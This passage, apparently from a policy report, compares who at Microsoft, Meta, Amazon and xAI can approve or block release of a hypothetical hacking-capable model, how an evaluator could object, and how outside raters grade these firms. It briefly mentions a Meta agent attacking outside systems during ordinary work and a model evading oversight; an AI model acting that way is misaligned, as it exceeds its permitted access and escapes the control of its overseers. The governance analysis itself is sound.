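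That argument would probably fail at Meta. Meta's main cyber scenarios compare an attack's cost and time with what would be feasible without any frontier AI, so a rival's dangerous model doesn't make Meta's look safer. Microsoft and Meta could therefore honestly rate the same model differently. Microsoft's baseline is reasonable for judging how much harm one more release adds, but it lets ratings fall as the industry's models become more dangerous.

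At Amazon, the evaluation team apparently decides whether the model has crossed the threshold, since it reports any crossing. Amazon compares the model with "other publicly available research or tools" but does not say whether a competitor's model counts as a tool.

xAI's classifier is unknown. xAI also writes that frontier models connected to software tools can already give attackers meaningful help with reconnaissance, writing attacks and planning. Serious help with cyberattacks would therefore not set Lantern apart from other frontier models, and its release would depend on whether someone thought the safeguards made the remaining risk acceptable.

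### Who can approve the partial fix, and who can refuse

Only Microsoft's executive officers or their delegates can approve the launch (stated), and only if safeguards have reduced the risk to low or medium. A rating that low is hard to justify for Lantern, because a patient attacker would nearly always succeed. If the rating stays high, Microsoft must pause both development and deployment. The executive officers can refuse a launch (stated). The unidentified people who re-rate the model after safeguards are added can also block it by leaving the rating at high (inferred).

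The head of product could improve on the original plan by offering Lantern only to vetted security firms and asking for a new rating, because Microsoft counts release to a small group of trusted users as a safeguard.

Meta has worked out this option in more detail. For a model with this level of hacking ability, it promises to study whether attackers or defenders would gain more, and to consider giving access to defenders such as large software companies and open-source projects. The chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, could approve that limited launch while holding back the public version, or refuse the launch altogether (both stated). The director can demand more tests or safeguards (stated) but probably can't stop Wang from going ahead (inferred).

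In either version of the launch, Meta still has to reduce the risk to moderate or lower. Wang would need evidence that the vetted users' accounts were hard to steal, because the filters would no longer be the main protection.

At Amazon, the development team applies the safeguards and senior leadership approves them (stated). As an example of adequate protection, Amazon describes safeguards that keep malicious users from reliably drawing out the dangerous ability. A 92% success rate in five attempts looks reliable, so leaders who approved the original plan would have to explain why that example did not apply. They can withhold approval (inferred), but it is unknown whether the chief security officer could do so alone. Amazon's examples of safeguards don't include limited release, although the list isn't exhaustive.

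xAI allows a partial fix in several forms. It may keep a model's full abilities for trusted parties, partners and government agencies, give consumers fewer features than businesses, or repeat the risk assessment. Its rule against going ahead with an unacceptable risk is firm, but the person who could approve the fix is unknown, and so is the person who could refuse it.

### Where Ferris can take her objection

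Microsoft's rules help Ferris the most. Each evaluation record must include any concerns about whether the test was valid or effective (stated). She could write that a week was too short, and the executive officers should see her concern because Microsoft sends them the documentation behind the ratings (inferred). Their duty to check for good-faith testing gives them a reason to act on it. If she doubts they will act, she can use an internal reporting channel, anonymously if she prefers, and Microsoft promises to protect her from retaliation (stated).

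Under the protocol Meta was planning, Ferris could report anonymously and would get updates on her complaint (stated), but Wang would be one of the people who read it.

Amazon describes no route for an evaluator who disagrees. Its appendix on security practices lists "when in doubt, escalate" and "no blame" among the principles it teaches staff. Ferris could reasonably rely on these principles and write to the chief security officer, who would already have the report (inferred). The message would still be an informal appeal to one of several people involved in the decision.

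xAI lists "employee escalation" as one way of finding out about incidents (stated). To whom Ferris would escalate is unknown, and the June framework no longer contains the earlier promise of protection.

California's act gives her an anonymous reporting channel at any of the companies it covers, but directors need to see the reports only once a quarter, and Lantern launches in a week. None of the four companies promises to hold a launch while it investigates an objection, so an appeal would work in time only if the person who received it could stop the launch.

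### The result falls just below the threshold

Now suppose Lantern solves 14 of the 20 puzzles, fails the network test and finds software flaws that only an expert could turn into attacks. Its safeguards are no better than before.

Amazon's sign-off rule probably stops applying (inferred). The evaluation team no longer has to tell the three recipients, so only Amazon's unidentified launch reviewers remain. Ferris would also lose her best route, since the chief security officer might never have heard of the problem.

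Microsoft would now probably rate Lantern a medium risk, but it doesn't make clear whether its executive officers must approve medium-risk models. The central review described in Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* would still catch some problems, but its staff have no stated power to refuse a launch.

Meta's approval rule still applies, because it covers every frontier model whatever its rating (stated). But the decision would rest on much less evidence. Lantern solves 14 puzzles and scores 70%, so Meta doesn't require the realistic tests. One more solved puzzle would have triggered those tests and a provisional high rating. Wang could approve or refuse the model without knowing how it behaves on a real network.

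The general test also still applies at xAI, since it covers every risk the company identifies (inferred). "Just below" has no public meaning there, because xAI has removed its numerical limits and hasn't published its risk tiers. This makes it harder to avoid review by scoring one point under a limit, but outsiders also can't tell whether anyone applied the test seriously.

### The model is for internal use only

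In the second variation, Lantern has the original, dangerous results, but the company cancels the launch and gives the model to its own engineers. An employee could still misuse the model, and a capable agent can attack outside systems during ordinary work or testing, as one of Meta's did in 2026.

Microsoft's approval rule probably doesn't cover internal use (inferred). Microsoft doesn't define deployment, but it refers to models it has "developed, used, and deployed", which suggests that its own use is separate from deployment. Screening still starts during training, and a high rating still limits who may handle the model's weights to core researchers and safety and security staff. That limit makes the model harder to steal, but it doesn't require anyone to approve giving 10,000 engineers access through an internal website.

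Amazon's sign-off rule probably stops applying as well, because Amazon promises to withhold unprotected models only from public release (inferred). The three recipients should still get the report on Lantern, since it depends on the test result, but they would have no stated decision to make.

Meta's rule still applies because its definition of deployment includes use by its own staff. This is an inference, since Meta adds that some requirements don't cover every kind of deployment. For internal use, Meta measures hacking ability on the base model, without the extra tools it adds when it tests a product, so Lantern could get a lower rating for internal use than for public launch. Meta would also not have to publish a preparedness report. It plans an internal-use risk report instead, with a summary for the authorities "as appropriate".

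xAI will proceed with "the use of the model" only if the risks are acceptable, so its test seems to cover internal use (inferred). But xAI requires its evaluations before "wider deployment", and staff might use Lantern for weeks before that. The December version was clearer on timing. In it, xAI said that it reviewed catastrophic risks, such as a model evading oversight, before extensive internal rollout.

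### The four companies side by side

The table covers the original case, and its last two rows cover the variations.

| | Microsoft | Meta | Amazon | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verb | Approve (stated) | Approve (stated) | Approve the safeguards (stated); decide on launch (inferred) | None for any person |
| Role | Executive officers for AI governance, or delegates (stated) | Chief AI officer (stated); the director may also have the power (wording conflicts) | Senior leadership (stated); membership unclear | Unknown |
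| Holder | Probably Brad Smith and Kevin Scott (inferred) | Alexandr Wang, last confirmed in July 2026; director unnamed | Peter DeSantis (inferred); others not confirmed | Unknown |
| Reporting steps to product leadership | 0 or 1 (inferred) | Wang 0; director 1 | DeSantis 0; chief security officer probably 1 (inferred) | Unknown |
| Appeal route | Evaluation record (inferred); anonymous channel (stated) | Planned channel that ends with the same two officers (stated) | None stated | "Employee escalation", recipient unknown |
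| Known use of the power | None | Ratings for Muse Spark; one delay, decision-maker unknown | None | None |
| Rule applies just below the threshold | Doubtful | Yes (stated) | Probably not (inferred) | Yes, with nobody identified (inferred) |
| Rule applies to internal use | Probably not (inferred) | Yes, with lighter tests (inferred) | Probably not (inferred) | Yes, with nobody identified (inferred) |

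Meta's zero is the best-supported number in the table. Alexandr Wang leads the laboratory, according to his profile on Meta's website, and by August 2025 he oversaw thousands of engineers and scientists, according to Fortune (2025).

Meta's rule covers Lantern in the most circumstances, but the person who applies it runs the laboratory that built the model. Microsoft's decision-makers may be further from the product, but they might not be involved if Lantern scored slightly lower or stayed inside the company.

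### How outside raters score the same companies

The most recent broad safety rating is the *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology. Seven outside experts graded nine companies from A to F using evidence available up to 3 June 2026. The index covers Meta and xAI but not Microsoft or Amazon.

| Domain | What it covers | Meta | xAI |
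|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | All six domains | D+ | F |
| Safety frameworks | How the company identifies, analyses, treats and governs risk | C− | D |
| Governance and accountability | Company structure and mandate; whistleblowing policy and record | D+ | F |
| Risk assessment | Tests the company has actually run or allowed | D+ | D− |

Meta has risen from sixth place to fourth since the previous edition, and xAI has fallen from fourth to seventh. This is consistent with the table above, in which Meta has a known decision-maker and xAI has none. But risk governance is only one of four indicators in the safety frameworks domain, and the experts graded whole domains, so neither company has a separate grade for it. In the governance domain, three of the four indicators concern whistleblowing. A company could therefore improve its grades in both domains without changing who approves a release.

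This probably explains why Meta's C− looks generous next to Wang's zero. The Future of Life Institute fairly credits Meta with more detail on identifying risks and modelling threats, but that has little to do with who decides. It recommends that Google DeepMind appoint an executive risk officer and that OpenAI stop its leaders from overriding their safety advisers. It lists no similar recommendation for Meta, although Wang can apparently override the director there.

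The index's reviewers judged Meta more harshly on dissent than the framework would suggest. They found the whistleblowing policy reasonable on paper but thought Meta had undermined it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement and suppressing dissent in other ways. This evidence about Meta's conduct should count for more than the planned protocol. Ferris might have a channel for dissent at Meta and still have good reason not to use it.

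The disagreement over xAI is partly about dates. The index was completed before xAI's June framework took effect, so xAI's D for safety frameworks applies to the December version. The reviewers said that no procedure connected a breached threshold to a deployment decision. That seems too strong, because the December version made deployment conditional on two numerical limits, though it allowed exceptions where the benefits were large enough. The criticism fits the June version better, since it dropped those limits.

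xAI also did not return the institute's survey, while Meta did. Companies that disclose little tend to get poor grades even if their private practice is better, and the same is true of every "unknown" in the table above. A low grade or an empty cell establishes that outsiders can't check the company, which is a real failing, but Lantern might still meet a stubborn risk owner at xAI.

SaferAI, a French nonprofit, also rates how AI companies manage risk. Its latest scores, their date and which of the four companies they cover are unconfirmed, so they cannot be used to check the table. Anyone comparing the scores with the table should first confirm which version of each framework SaferAI scored.

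METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares twelve published policies, including those of all four companies, but it lists Meta's and xAI's documents under the names of versions that have since been replaced.

Ratings of published frameworks assess documents rather than conduct, as does most of the table above. Only the row on known use depends on what the companies did. The index's risk assessment domain comes closer to measuring conduct because it covers completed tests rather than promises, and both companies did slightly worse there than on their frameworks.
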